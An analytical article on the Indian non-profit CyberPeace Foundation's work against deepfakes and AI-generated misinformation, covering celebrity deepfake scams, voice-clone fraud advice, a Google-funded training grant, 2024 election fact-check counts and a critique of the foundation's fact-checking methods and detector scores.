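# CyberPeace Foundation's Work on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Misinformation in India

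## The foundation and its early warnings about celebrity deepfakes and AI scams

CyberPeace Foundation, also called CyberPeace, is an Indian non-profit based in New Delhi that works on cybersecurity and online safety. Vineet Kumar, a former chief technical officer of the Jharkhand state police, founded it in 2005. It registered in 2013 as a society, a legal form for Indian non-profits. Since 2023 it has also worked on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

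Much of the foundation's earlier work was teaching, usually alongside a public body or a technology company. In December 2018 it began Digital Shakti, an online safety campaign for young women, with the National Commission for Women, and its staff met 60,000 women in six states. In 2019 it ran workshops on cybercrime investigation for police officers with the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, and with Google's support. In 2020 it held a schools competition on online safety and fake news with UNESCO and the national schools council NCERT. In 2021 it joined the Ministry of Education in a project to train 500,000 students. When deepfakes became a public worry in India, the foundation could therefore warn people through the classrooms and police contacts it already had. A grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, later paid for more training.

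### Face swaps, voice clones, lip sync and cheapfakes

Synthetic media is any video, audio or image that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Deepfakes are synthetic media that misrepresent real people, and they take a few technical forms.

A face swap puts one person's face onto footage of another. The software learns the target's face from pictures, then redraws it over the original face frame by frame, leaving the body, clothes and room unchanged. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. The software learns the distinctive features of the voice from a recording, then reads out whatever text the user types. A lip-synced video uses real footage of the person, and the software redraws only the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Scammers often use a voice clone as the soundtrack, so that the person appears to be speaking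 the words.

A cheapfake involves no AI at all. Someone cuts a speech so that its meaning changes, splices two clips together, or puts a false caption on an old video. Looking for odd skin or a badly matched mouth is no use against a cheapfake, since every frame may be authentic; the viewer has to find the original and compare. (Journalists do not all use the word this way. Open Magazine's *Damned by Deepfakes* applies it to AI fakes that are easy to make.)

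The material needed to make a fake has become much easier to get. In late 2023, Open Magazine explained that a good face swap needed a large number of images of the victim, so film stars and politicians were the usual targets. The need for many samples no longer offers much protection against voice cloning. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, publicly available apps can now reproduce a voice from less than a minute of audio, which can come from a social media video or a voice message.

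### The Mandanna and Tendulkar videos

In November 2023, a user of X posted a clip of the British influencer Zara Patel entering a lift, alongside an altered version with the face of Rashmika Mandanna, a film actress popular in south India and, since *Pushpa: The Rise*, in the rest of the country. The user wanted to warn people how common such fakes had become, and the post went viral.

The clip was an imperfect face swap. About one second in, as the woman steps into the lift, her face visibly changes from Patel's to Mandanna's. The user pointed this out but added that the clip was good enough to fool ordinary viewers. Mandanna called the episode "extremely scary". She wrote that she had family and friends to support her, but would have been devastated if it had happened when she was a college student. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, reminded platforms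 that they had to remove reported misinformation within 36 hours. A debate over deepfake law followed and was still going on in 2026.

Two months after the Mandanna clip, which advertised nothing, a fake video of the retired cricketer Sachin Tendulkar promoted a gaming app called Skyward Aviator Quest. In the 30-second advertisement, Tendulkar seemed to urge viewers, in Hindi, to download the app. According to The Week, the pitch was that the app was an easy way to earn money quickly and that his daughter Sara used it regularly.

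Alphonso (2024), in *Sachin Tendulkar Calls Out Deepfake Impersonating Him To Promote Betting App*, analysed the advertisement for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture or video frame online, led to an interview that Tendulkar had given to the YouTube channel Curly Tales in April 2023. The footage of Tendulkar was therefore real, but the words were not his. Alphonso judged the voice identical to Tendulkar's and concluded that it was an AI voice clone. That conclusion rests on listening, whereas anyone can check the match with the interview. BOOM had already reported on similar Facebook advertisements that used cloned voices of the actor Shah Rukh Khan, the cricketer Virat Kohli and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani, among others.

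Tendulkar responded on X on 15 January 2024. He called the videos fake, asked everyone to report such "videos, ads & apps" in large numbers, and told platforms to act quickly on complaints. He also tagged the Maharashtra cyber police and Chandrasekhar. Indian users could still download the app from Apple's App Store that day. The Week reported that within days, police opened a criminal case against the app by registering a first information report.

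### What the foundation told viewers to check

CyberPeace used the case to teach. In CyberPeace's *Deepfake Alert* the foundation retold the story, repeated Tendulkar's call to report such material, and gave readers five things to check:

1. Unnatural facial movements and expressions, and trouble with lip sync.
2. Awkward body movements or inconsistencies in posture.
3. Mismatches between the sound and the movement of the lips.
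4. The background and the content, especially when a famous person endorses something unexpected.
5. The person's official channels or accounts, to confirm that the video is genuine.

The first three items rely on the viewer noticing the software's mistakes, and lip sync appears twice. They suit the technology of the time reasonably well. New speech over an old interview has to match the speaker's mouth, and in early 2024 it often matched badly. A viewer following the first item would notice a flaw like Mandanna's changing face. But developers of generators work to remove these faults, so the advice becomes less useful with each new version of the software.

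The fourth item combines another visual flaw, a strange background, with an unexpected endorsement, which remains implausible however good the picture is. The foundation makes this point more strongly elsewhere in the same post, where it treats a celebrity's promise that an app will make people money as a red flag in itself. The Tendulkar deepfake promoted a get-rich-quick game, so this warning would have applied even if the video had been flawless.

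Looking at the person's official channels is the most reliable check on the list because the result does not depend on how convincing the fake is. From 15 January, anyone who opened Tendulkar's X account would have seen that he had disowned the video. Before he posted, however, his account would have shown neither an endorsement nor a denial, and a viewer could have read that silence either way. It is therefore safer to treat an endorsement as false until the person's own account confirms it than to look only for a denial.

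Friends Against Scams, a British anti-scam scheme, tells the public that research shows even careful listeners cannot reliably distinguish a cloned voice from a real one. This claim is a one-line summary in a factsheet, and it does not cover how well people judge faces. Indian cases suggest that cheaply made deepfakes still have visible flaws. The Quint, for example, noted poor synchronisation between sound and picture and strange facial expressions in a celebrity investment video.

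A slipping face or a mistimed mouth is a good reason to reject a video, but the absence of such glitches doesn't show that a video is real. A viewer who has learned to look for them may even be more likely to believe a well-made fake. The foundation's list does not make this distinction, and it puts official channels last, after four items about examining the video itself.

### From celebrity advertisements to calls from relatives

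Later scams used the same method as the Tendulkar video to promote investment schemes instead of games. According to The Quint, scammers alter video and audio of a well-known person so that they seem to boast of quick returns, then publish the result as an advertisement or post. A link or phone number takes the viewer to a fake website or a chat. Outlook Money reports that a 59-year-old man in Pune lost Rs 4.3 million to a supposed AI trading platform between February and May 2025, after seeing a deepfake of the Infosys founder N. R. Narayana Murthy and his wife, the author Sudha Murty. It also reports that two Bengaluru residents had earlier lost a combined Rs 8.3 million to Rs 9.5 million after similar videos of Murthy and Ambani. In December 2025, news reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Sudha Murty Used in Investment Scam* (2025) described another fake video of Murty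 promoting an investment scheme.

The foundation's advice on Tendulkar applies almost unchanged to these cases. They involved exactly the kind of money-making endorsements it warned about, and the Pune fraud ran for months, which left plenty of time to check the couple's own accounts.

Phone scams require different advice because the listener has no face, posture or background to inspect, and a mother who hears what sounds like her son has no verified account to check. Telecomlive's *Use secret family code for phone money transfers, advises cyber expert* covers a Bengaluru workshop on the psychology of scams that CyberPeace held with the Google Safety Engineering Centre. Anindita Mishra, a master trainer at the foundation, told participants that families should agree on code words for any conversation about sending money.

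This was one of several sessions on fraud. CyberPeace's *Using incognito mode and VPN may still not ensure total privacy* recounts a police awareness programme in Tirupati, where the foundation's senior manager I. L. Narasimha Rao warned students that criminals can follow people's digital footprints and use them for impersonation. CyberPeace's *National Capacity Building Workshops on Cybersecurity, Cyber Hygiene and Financial Safety* describes sessions on digital fraud for students, traders and NGOs. The top civil servant in India's Department of Financial Services and representatives of Mastercard attended.

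### One scam, step by step

Training slides from CIET-NCERT, the educational technology arm of the national schools council, explain how family-emergency scam calls work, under the heading "Mummy, I am in trouble".

The scammer first collects a short voice clip from reels, status updates, calls or videos. Rao's warning about digital footprints applies here, as does the suggestion from Moneylife Foundation, an Indian non-profit, that people think about voice-cloning fraud before they upload a video. This caution offers weak protection, because a minute of speech is enough to clone a voice and a friend may already have posted it.

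AI then turns the clip into a crying or panicked voice. Of the five checks on the Tendulkar list, only the advice about audio quality applies here, and to use it a frightened parent would have to judge by ear whether the voice is real, which even careful listeners cannot do reliably. The caller's apparent distress also provides an excuse for a voice that sounds slightly wrong.

The caller then demands immediate payment by bank transfer or through UPI, India's instant payment system. At this point, the family can ask for Mishra's code word. A scammer who has cloned a daughter's voice still won't know a word she has never said in public. This works only if the family chose the word beforehand, a stranger couldn't guess it from social media, and the person taking the call remembers to ask for it.

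Throughout, the caller keeps up the pressure and avoids an ordinary callback. The remedy in the slides is to call the person on a saved number and also use the family safe word. Hanging up ends the pressure, and the new call uses a line the scammer does not control.

A recent case shows why the callback matters more than the code word. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what seemed to be the voice of Ajoy, an acquaintance. The voice said that a relative was in a private hospital and needed money urgently. Within an hour, the man had transferred Rs 95,990. He then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called. That check exposed the scam immediately, but he made it only after he had paid. A family code word would probably not have saved him, because few people agree on secret words with acquaintances, whereas a callback works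 for anyone whose number is already in the phone.

Once the money has gone, the remaining step is to call 1930, India's cyber-fraud helpline, as fast as possible. Seth reports that the government's fraud-reporting system had helped to save a total of about Rs 112 billion by the end of June 2026. Indians lost about Rs 225 billion to cyber fraud in 2025 alone. The government publishes no separate figure for voice cloning, so its share of those losses is unknown, but the totals are a reason to rely more on the callback than on recovering the money.

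### INTERPOL's 2026 campaign

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, included generative AI scams among the five threats in its Think Twice campaign of December 2024 (INTERPOL, 2024). On 19 October 2026 it launched a campaign specifically about them. INTERPOL (2026) describes three short AI-generated videos and says that synthetic media crime, which once seemed a threat mainly to public figures, now increasingly reaches private citizens. Mandanna had worried about this in 2023. INTERPOL's examples are a colleague on a video call who wants a bank transfer, a relative in difficulty, and an online relationship that seems genuine.

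*Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026), published by the face-comparison software company CaraComp, quotes the campaign's slogan as "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait." It credits the wording to *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026), a Cyprus Mail article on the Cypriot police's part in the campaign.

The slogan does not require anyone to study a face. Toshinobu Yasuhira, who directs INTERPOL's innovation centre, gave a reason not to rely on visible flaws: "AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam" (quoted in The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams*, 2026). His examples were spelling mistakes, inconsistent branding and clumsy formatting, so he was speaking more of messages than of video, but the same reasoning applies to a badly synced mouth.

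Compared with INTERPOL's advice, the foundation's Tendulkar advice looks dated in its emphasis. Its fifth item is equivalent to INTERPOL's "validate", but it has no equivalent of "wait", and most of the list is about inspection. Mishra's code word is much closer to INTERPOL's advice, and more specific, since the slogan doesn't explain how to validate a voice. Neither the code word nor the callback helps much with INTERPOL's third example, the online relationship, because a victim who has only known the other person online has no older phone number to call, and any code word would have come from the scammer.

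## The Google-funded training programme and the 2024 general election

On 19 October 2023, Google announced a $4 million grant from Google.org to the CyberPeace Foundation. The foundation was to use the money to teach 40 million people across India fact-checking techniques and responsible behaviour online.

Forty million people is about one in twenty of India's internet users, based on the figure of more than 820 million for March 2024 in The Tribune's *Ivory Tower*. The budget works out at ten US cents per person, too little to pay for much teaching, so the plan relied on other organisations. According to CyberPeace, about 100 local partners, including colleges, media organisations, government bodies and other non-profits, would pass on the foundation's material over three years. The foundation promised 650 hours of free material in English and 15 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali,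 Santali and Maithili. It also promised regional helplines and quick-response teams with skills in digital forensics, social media analysis and fact-checking.

The foundation described its targets in two incompatible ways. On its programme page, the 40 million people include at least 9 million who are "underserved", meaning young people, women, rural communities and the elderly. In CyberPeace's *Google For India 2023*, all 40 million are underserved, and the 9 million are volunteers who would fight misinformation. The first version is more plausible, because Outlook Startup's report of the official statement also treats underserved groups as part of the 40 million, and the second version would need roughly one volunteer for every four people taught. Anyone checking whether the programme met its targets will first have to settle which version is right, because a villager who watched one video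 would count towards 9 million underserved people but not towards 9 million volunteers.

### What the grant produced

The three years after the announcement ended in October 2026. A search found no published results, such as the number of people reached or a test of what they had learned. The foundation may have reported to Google privately or published figures somewhere harder to find.

Individual events are better documented. CyberPeace's *Cyber First Responders* describes a workshop for journalists on 9 October 2025 at the Indian School of Business (ISB) in Hyderabad, supported by Google.org. It was scheduled for two and a half hours. Participants tried out verification tools, checked claims live and worked through cases in groups, according to ISB's *Workshops*. Google's representatives discussed reverse image search, a search engine for existing fact-checks, and SynthID, Google's watermark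 for AI-generated content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Most Fake News Was On Politics, Religion, Finds ISB Chief*. This is sensible training, and reverse image search works on cheapfakes as well as deepfakes. But attendance figures alone would not show whether the training was effective.

Measuring whether people judge content better after the training takes an experiment. The organisers would show the same mix of real and fake clips to people who had taken the training, ideally some weeks earlier, and to similar people still waiting for it. They would have to score answers on the real clips too, because someone who has learned to distrust everything will catch every fake but also ignore a genuine warning from the police.

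A large experiment in India has tested whether media literacy teaching works. In Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), one of the experiment's researchers called it the first large-scale evidence that such programmes can work, and said that "until now, we didn't actually know". Google had made its grant two years earlier, so the foundation began its programme with reasonable hope but without this evidence. The finding is encouraging for the foundation's work in schools, but less helpful for its work with adults, who make up much of the grant's target group. The researcher still wanted to see similar experiments with adults, in community centres and workplaces or over WhatsApp.

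### The foundation's part in the election

India voted in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024, when the grant was about six months old. The planned fact-check unit and quick-response teams would have suited that election well, but it is not clear that they were already at work. Searches found no election fact-checks, advisories, training sessions or press comments by the foundation from the campaign or the months before it. Those searches did not cover everything the foundation posted or every interview its staff gave, so they may have missed some of its work. CyberPeace's *#FactCheck* carries a run of fact-checks from March 2026, which shows that a unit was working by then but not whether it was working in 2024.

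Inc42's *Following Gemini Row, Google Strengthens Checks On AI-Generated Content Before Elections* reported that Google also supported Shakti, a consortium of Indian news publishers and fact-checkers, ahead of the vote. A different alliance ran a WhatsApp service for suspected deepfakes. No source found for this report links the foundation to either group, and sharing a funder with Shakti does not make the foundation a member.

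Checking the person's own accounts, the last item in the foundation's Tendulkar advice, would have helped with one of the best-known fakes of the campaign.

### The Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh videos

In April 2024, two clips circulated in which the Bollywood stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to say that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had broken campaign promises and failed to deal with critical economic problems during his two terms. The clip of Khan ran 30 seconds and the clip of Singh 41 seconds. Both ended with the election symbol of Congress, the main opposition party, and the slogan "Vote for Justice, Vote for Congress". According to a Reuters review carried by NDTV, the clips together drew more than half a million views in about a week.

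Like the Tendulkar advertisement, these clips laid a false voice over real footage. On 16 April, Adhikari (2024), in *Clips of actor Aamir Khan slamming BJP, supporting Congress use deepfake audio*, traced the Khan clip to the actor's own show, *Satyamev Jayate*. The Singh clip reversed the message of the original footage, in which, as Index on Censorship notes, he had praised Modi.

Singh warned his followers on X about deepfakes on 19 April, the first day of voting. Khan's spokesperson said that he was alarmed. Eastern Eye reports that Facebook, X and at least eight fact-checking sites agreed that the clips were fake or altered. It also reports that Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson, had shared the clip of Singh with her 16,000 followers. Reuters could not establish who had made the videos, according to The Daily Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries*, and Paul's post is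 not evidence that Congress produced the one she shared.

### How much of the misinformation used AI

Fakes like these were a small part of what fact-checkers dealt with. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analysed 258 election fact-checks by BOOM in English, Hindi and Bangla from 1 March to 31 May. Twelve, just under 5%, involved AI: three deepfakes and nine voice clones. (BOOM lists the two separately, although a voice clone that fakes a real person's speech is also a deepfake in the wider sense.) Old or unrelated pictures and videos accounted for 111, and cropped, edited or otherwise manipulated ones for 53.

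The AI items included a cloned Rahul Gandhi resigning from his party, Congress, and a speech about beef exports by the Muslim politician Asaduddin Owaisi, altered so that he recited a Hindu hymn. A cheapfake could do at least as much damage. In one edited video, the home minister, Amit Shah, seemed to promise to end quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. In the original, from 2023, he promised to scrap a quota for Muslims in one state, Telangana.

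BOOM's figures cover only the claims it checked, so they cannot show how common AI fakes were in India. A newsroom picks claims that seem important and that its staff can verify, in languages they read. Each fact-check counts once, however many people saw the fake. Journalists never see much of what circulates in private WhatsApp groups, and they also miss voice clones so convincing that nobody questions them. Verified social media accounts had shared just over half of the claims BOOM counted, but that proportion may partly reflect where fact-checkers look.

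In May 2024, BOOM published 128 fact-checks, 12 of which involved AI. Only two of those 12 were among the month's 101 election fact-checks, while the other ten were among the 27 on other subjects. One month at one newsroom is a small sample, but it suggests that the foundation's early focus on scams and celebrity endorsements matched how people were using AI better than a focus on politics would have. The count of two election cases is open to argument, since Jacob describes three voice clones from the days before Delhi voted on 25 May, and one of them may have been classed differently.

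Other counts gave similar results. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 items between 1 February and 4 June and found cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage the most common. Only 2% of the stories that Shakti reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy Press. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because fact-checkers tend to pick from the same viral posts and so miss the same content. A better measure of prevalence would start from what people receive. Tech Policy Press mentions a study in Uttar Pradesh that came closer to this, with 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and 500 mobile internet users, but it was limited to one state and to messages that had gone viral.

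Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a deepfake detector, had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but processed only 800 to 1,000 over three months. He told Rebelo (2024), in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*, that most research and development had gone into English, so a convincing lip-synced video in Hindi or another Indian language still took money and a dedicated team. Voice clones required much less. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic media for a living, said that cloning ten people's voices would cost less than five dollars. BOOM's count of nine voice clones and three deepfakes is consistent with this difference in cost.

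Jadoun also said that a face swap now needed only one picture and less than three minutes, so the shortage of video fakes was unlikely to last. Vatsa rejected the idea that people had exaggerated the danger. He argued that one or two very convincing deepfakes could cause serious disruption, much as a bowler in cricket needs only one good ball out of six to take a wicket. A low count of fakes doesn't refute his argument, because it concerns the worst case. The count also doesn't show whether the fakes that circulated changed any votes, which Rebelo thought would take a longer study to determine.

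### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group that fights false information, set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which took its cases from the public instead of editors. In March 2024, the alliance and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, opened a WhatsApp tipline for the unit. Anyone who suspected that a recording was AI-generated could forward it to the number, and the unit's staff examined it and sent back an assessment.

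The unit received hundreds of audio and video files, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). It checked only whether AI had made or altered each recording, and left 12 partner media organisations, working in several languages, to check whether the claims were true. This split is useful because a politician can lie in a genuine video. Where a partner had already checked a claim, the unit included that fact-check in its reply. It also published detailed reports that showed readers how to examine synthetic media themselves.

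A tipline can pick up material from private chats that a newsroom would miss. Its sample is biased, though, because it depends on people who know the number and already have doubts, so a fake that fools everyone in a chat goes unreported. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, told Deccan Herald that most of the manipulated material people sent had been made with simple methods, without AI. This is in one respect stronger evidence for the importance of cheapfakes than BOOM's count, because the unit had specifically asked for AI fakes. Among the AI material, audio was more common than deepfake video, according to the headline of ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*.

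The tipline did roughly what the foundation's grant plan set out for its helplines and quick-response teams. If the foundation publishes an account of their work, the tipline would be a fair comparison.

### The Indian School of Business study

Six months after the election, the foundation helped to launch *Fact-Checking India*, a study of misinformation in general. The launch took place on 20 December 2024 at the CyberPeace Dialogue in Delhi, according to ISB's *Unmasking Misinformation* (2024). The study's four authors are Vineet Kumar, the foundation's founder, and three ISB researchers. ISB calls the study a collaboration with the foundation, but ISB's *Social media fuels fake news* (2025) describes it as "ISB-led", which suggests that the foundation was the junior partner. The two organisations also work together on detection software, policy research and a series of workshops for journalists,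 according to ISB's *Grants and Collaboration*.

*Fact-Checking India* (Gangwar, Roy and colleagues, 2024) combines a set of fake news stories with a survey. It sorts the stories into six themes: politics, health, crime, entertainment, religion and a general category. According to Deccan Chronicle, the sample contains more than 500 items from 2022 to 2024, taken from fact-checkers such as Alt News and BOOM. It therefore has the same selection problem as BOOM's count. The researchers traced 61% of cases to X and 34% to Facebook, but WhatsApp messages are private and harder to search than public posts on X.

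The main result also contains an arithmetic error. The abstract lists politics at 46% of the stories, general topics at 33.6% and religion at 16.8%, and gives their total as 94%, but these figures add up to 96.4%. Deccan Chronicle gives the figure for politics as 43.6% in one place and 46% in another. Politics is the largest category either way, but the lower figure is probably correct because it makes the total exactly 94% and fits the newspaper's statement that politics and religion together came to 60%.

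More than 5,500 people answered the survey. About three quarters said they relied mainly on social media for news, and only 18.97% said they verified news before sharing it. The most common reasons for sharing were to raise awareness (61%) and concern for safety (60%), so many people who forward a fake may believe they are helping others. Gangwar and colleagues recommend awareness campaigns, especially for people aged 18 to 24, whom they found among the most susceptible. The foundation runs such campaigns, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Susceptibility to fake news also does not reliably predict who loses money, as the victims in the Pune and Kolkata frauds were men aged 59 and 67. ISB's summary omits how the researchers recruited respondents, so the percentages cannot be assumed to represent Indian internet users as a whole.

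The study provides little information about AI-generated misinformation. Its six themes are all based on subject matter, so a voice clone of a politician and a ten-year-old photograph with a false caption both count as politics. The Tribune reported a "surge" in fake news and deepfakes in its headline, and NDTV reported a significant rise, but neither gives an earlier year's figure for comparison. The only figure on deepfakes comes from the survey, in which 48.22% of respondents said they had come across one on social media. This measures what people believe they have seen, so it may include people who mistook a crude edit for a deepfake and miss people who thought a deepfake was real.

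## How the foundation fact-checks AI-generated media, 2025 to 2026

Indian fact-checkers examined far more AI-generated media in 2025 than in 2024, an election year. Alt News checked seven AI-generated images or videos in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to its *Deepfakes and AI supercharged disinformation, propaganda in 2025 like never before*. In ten of the 39 cases, political parties, politicians or news media had spread the fake as real. Alt News' *Political misinformation in 2025* puts the year's total at 486 fact-checks, so AI accounted for about 8%. BOOM's AI-related checks rose from 108 to 219, which it puts at 20.5% of its 2025 output. Each newsroom chooses what to check, so the steep rise at both is more informative than the gap between their percentages, although editors' growing interest in AI may explain part of the rise.

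CyberPeace's Research Wing publishes its own fact-checks. Of the twelve newest on the CyberPeace fact-check page in early December 2026, seven dealt with AI-generated or AI-altered media. The other five covered genuine videos with false descriptions, such as footage of a village fire in Arunachal Pradesh that a user presented as an army attack in Manipur.

### From a viral post to a verdict

The checks follow a template (summary, claim, fact check, conclusion), and from them it is possible to reconstruct the usual procedure:

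1. Record the claim. The researchers quote the post, link to it and usually save a copy on an archive site, in case the user deletes it.
2. Inspect the footage for visual flaws.
3. Search for a source. The researchers take keyframes, which are still images from the video, and run a reverse image search, often with Google Lens. They also search for news reports.
4. Run a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media.
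5. Publish a verdict, with screenshots of the results.

The order of these steps varies, and few checks include them all. *AI-Generated Video Falsely Linked to Fresh US Strikes on Iran*, one of CyberPeace's fullest checks, examines a clip of soldiers running from explosions. The researchers searched keyframes and found no credible source, noted that soldiers and vehicles looked distorted, ran the clip through two AI detectors, and looked for news coverage. The news search added little, because the NDTV article they cite is about US-Iran tensions in general. The check links only to the Instagram post, not to an archived copy, so readers will lose access to the clip if the user deletes the post.

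Other checks leave out more. In CyberPeace's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shows Mishandling of Baggage at Indian Airport*, the researchers archived the post and inspected the footage but describe no search for its source. They report that Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, found "a significant portion" of the footage to be AI-generated, but they give no score. For CyberPeace's *Viral Video of ‘Hatha Yogi’ Meditating on Snowy Mountain Is AI-Generated*, they looked for news reports but mention no reverse image search. The lack of news coverage is weak evidence that the video is fake, since few newspapers would cover a man balancing on one hand in the snow even if it were real.

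### The Surinder Choudhary video

The foundation's strongest fact-checks are of real footage with fake audio, as in the Tendulkar advertisement. On 20 January 2026, an Instagram account called Conflict Watch posted a clip of Surinder Choudhary, the deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir. In it, he seemed to call Prime Minister Modi an agent of the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service, and to predict that Kashmir would soon become part of Pakistan.

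Three days later the foundation published *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi* (2026). Its researchers had used Google Lens to find a longer video with identical pictures, which the local news outlet JKUpdate had uploaded to YouTube on the day of the Instagram post. It showed Choudhary talking to reporters at a party convention. He criticised a former chief minister, demanded full statehood for the territory, and said that anyone trying to divide it was following Pakistan's agenda. He did not call Modi an ISI agent, so the fake had kept his subject, Pakistan's designs on Kashmir, but changed whom he accused.

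The original recording supports the verdict regardless of how the fake was made. The matching images show that both videos come from the same occasion. If the full recording contains different words, someone has changed the audio, and any reader can confirm this by watching the recording.

This argument does not rule out the possibility that JKUpdate cut the remarks out of its own upload. The Quint's *Digitally Altered Clip of Surinder Choudhary Calling PM Modi ‘ISI Agent’ Viral* largely rules this out. The Quint's fact-checkers independently found the same YouTube video, then slowed down the viral clip and saw that Choudhary's lips did not match the words about Modi. The foundation's researchers do not mention checking his lip movements.

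The researchers also extracted the sound and ran it through Aurigin, an audio detector from a Swiss company. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit uses it too, according to Newschecker's *Did PM Modi, Rajnath Singh Admit to Paying Taliban to Attack Pakistan?*. Aurigin classed the voice as "partially AI-generated", which would fit a fabricated passage joined to genuine speech. The Quint got a less decisive result from Deepfake-O-Meter, where only two of several detection modules indicated AI, but its verdict was just as secure because it had the original. The detectors help determine whether the false voice came from AI or another source, such as a human mimic, which hardly matters to a viewer deciding whether Choudhary said it.

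The same approach has worked for very different targets. CyberPeace's *AI-Altered Clip Falsely Attributes Taliban Comments to General Upendra Dwivedi* (2026) examines a clip in which India's army chief seems to complain that the government did nothing but send money to the Taliban. The researchers traced it to footage that the news agency ANI had posted a day earlier, in which he discussed military readiness, and found a matching newspaper report. The Statesman's *Govt debunks deepfake video of Indian Army Chief, flags Pakistani propaganda* reports that the government's fact-checking unit also rejected the clip. The ANI recording is the better evidence, because the government has an interest in discrediting a video that attacks its policy.

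An earlier check, CyberPeace's *The Video of Virat Kohli Promoting Online Casino Mobile App*, examined a clip that promised casino users a profit of Rs 50,000 in three days. The original interview, published by the broadcaster Graham Bensinger in late 2023, did not contain those words. A more recent video of "Kohli" dancing at a wedding involved no AI; the foundation found that it showed a lookalike at a party on a cruise ship.

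Finding the original footage can also show that a video is real. In 2025 Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, claimed that an old clip of him saying the ISI had recruited more Hindus than Muslims in India was a deepfake. Alt News traced the clip to a lecture he gave in 2014 and found that he had made the remark. In November 2026 the foundation examined another clip, in which Doval seemed to praise Pakistan's space partnership with China, and traced it to a foreign ministry video that contained no such remarks. The foundation's Tendulkar advice would suggest relying on Doval's denials, but anyone who did so would have wrongly concluded that the 2014 clip was fake.

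### Scenes with no original

When AI has generated a whole scene, the foundation has no authentic recording to compare it with, so its verdicts rely much more on visual flaws and AI-detection tools.

CyberPeace's *AI-Generated War Video Falsely Linked to Israel-Iran Tensions Goes Viral* examines a clip of fighter jets over burning towers, which a Facebook user presented as an Iranian attack on Israel. The researchers noticed "irregularities in the visuals and motion patterns" but do not specify them. Hive rated the clip 62% likely to be AI-generated, and Sightengine, another commercial detector, rated it 99% likely. The researchers write that their research "confirms" that the video is AI-generated, but they do not describe any search for its source or for news of the attack.

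CyberPeace's *AI-Generated Footage Misleadingly Shared as Rawalakot Protest Video* (2026) gives readers more to examine. The clip shows a man firing a pistol, supposedly during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Two men on a motorcycle ride towards the shooting, and the passenger's head and hands move in a distorted way. The distortion is better evidence than the route, since a rider may not have noticed the gun. The AI detectors Hive and Sightengine gave scores of 63% and 99%. The researchers again describe no search.

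| Clip | Flaws described | Search for a source | Detector result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary on Modi | None | Found the original | Aurigin: partly AI |
| Army chief on the Taliban | None | Found the original and a news report | MeVer: signs of AI |
| Jets over Israel | Unspecified | None described | Hive 62%, Sightengine 99% |
| Rawalakot gunman | Distorted passenger, odd route | None described | Hive 63%, Sightengine 99% |
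| US strikes on Iran | Distorted soldiers and vehicles | Found no source | Sightengine 66%, DetectVideo AI 72% |
| Airport baggage | Bags falling with no visible handler | None described | Hive: no score given |
| Yogi in the snow | Unnatural balance, other artefacts | Found no news reports | One Deepfake-O-Meter module: AI |
| Kamchatka earthquake | Unspecified | None described | Human Meter 75%, DetectVideoAI 53% |

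The earthquake check, from around the start of December 2026, has the weakest support. An Instagram user had claimed that a video of shaking buildings showed a real earthquake in Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 28 November. The foundation declared the video AI-generated, citing unspecified inconsistencies and two scores, one of them barely above half. It may well be right, but five of its twelve newest checks concerned real videos with the wrong story attached, and this one could likewise be authentic footage of an older earthquake. In that case the Instagram user's claim would still be false, but the foundation would be wrong that AI had made the video. A reverse image search could have exposed such a mistake.

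Searching for a video's source is worthwhile even when the scene is invented, because the makers of such videos sometimes publish them openly. In 2025, the news outlets Republic and News18 presented a video of a lioness sniffing a man asleep in an Indian street as real. Alt News traced it to a YouTube channel that stated the content was digitally created. Alt News also found the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in a video that supposedly showed a tour of a new palace for Modi.

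Other recordings of the same event can also establish whether an image is real. In November 2026 an image showed Donald Trump and Xi Jinping dining together at a summit while Vladimir Putin watched from another table. The foundation found Chinese state television footage of all three at one table. The footage was much better evidence than the scores of 99% and 77% the foundation also reported.

### What a detector score means

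Developers train a detector on authentic and AI-generated media until it learns patterns that tend to separate them. The detector then checks new clips for those patterns and reports a score. A score of 62% means a 62% chance that the clip is AI-generated only if, among many similar clips with that score, about 62% turn out to be AI-generated. The foundation cites no test of this for the tools it uses.

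In the foundation's own results, the two tools' scales match poorly. Sightengine gave far higher scores than Hive on the Israel-Iran and Rawalakot clips, but on the banquet image Hive gave 99% and Sightengine 77%. The Rawalakot check also words the two results differently, describing Hive's as a "63 per cent probability of being AI-generated" and Sightengine's as "99 per cent AI-generated". The second phrase could mean that AI made 99% of the footage, rather than that the footage is 99% likely to be AI-generated.

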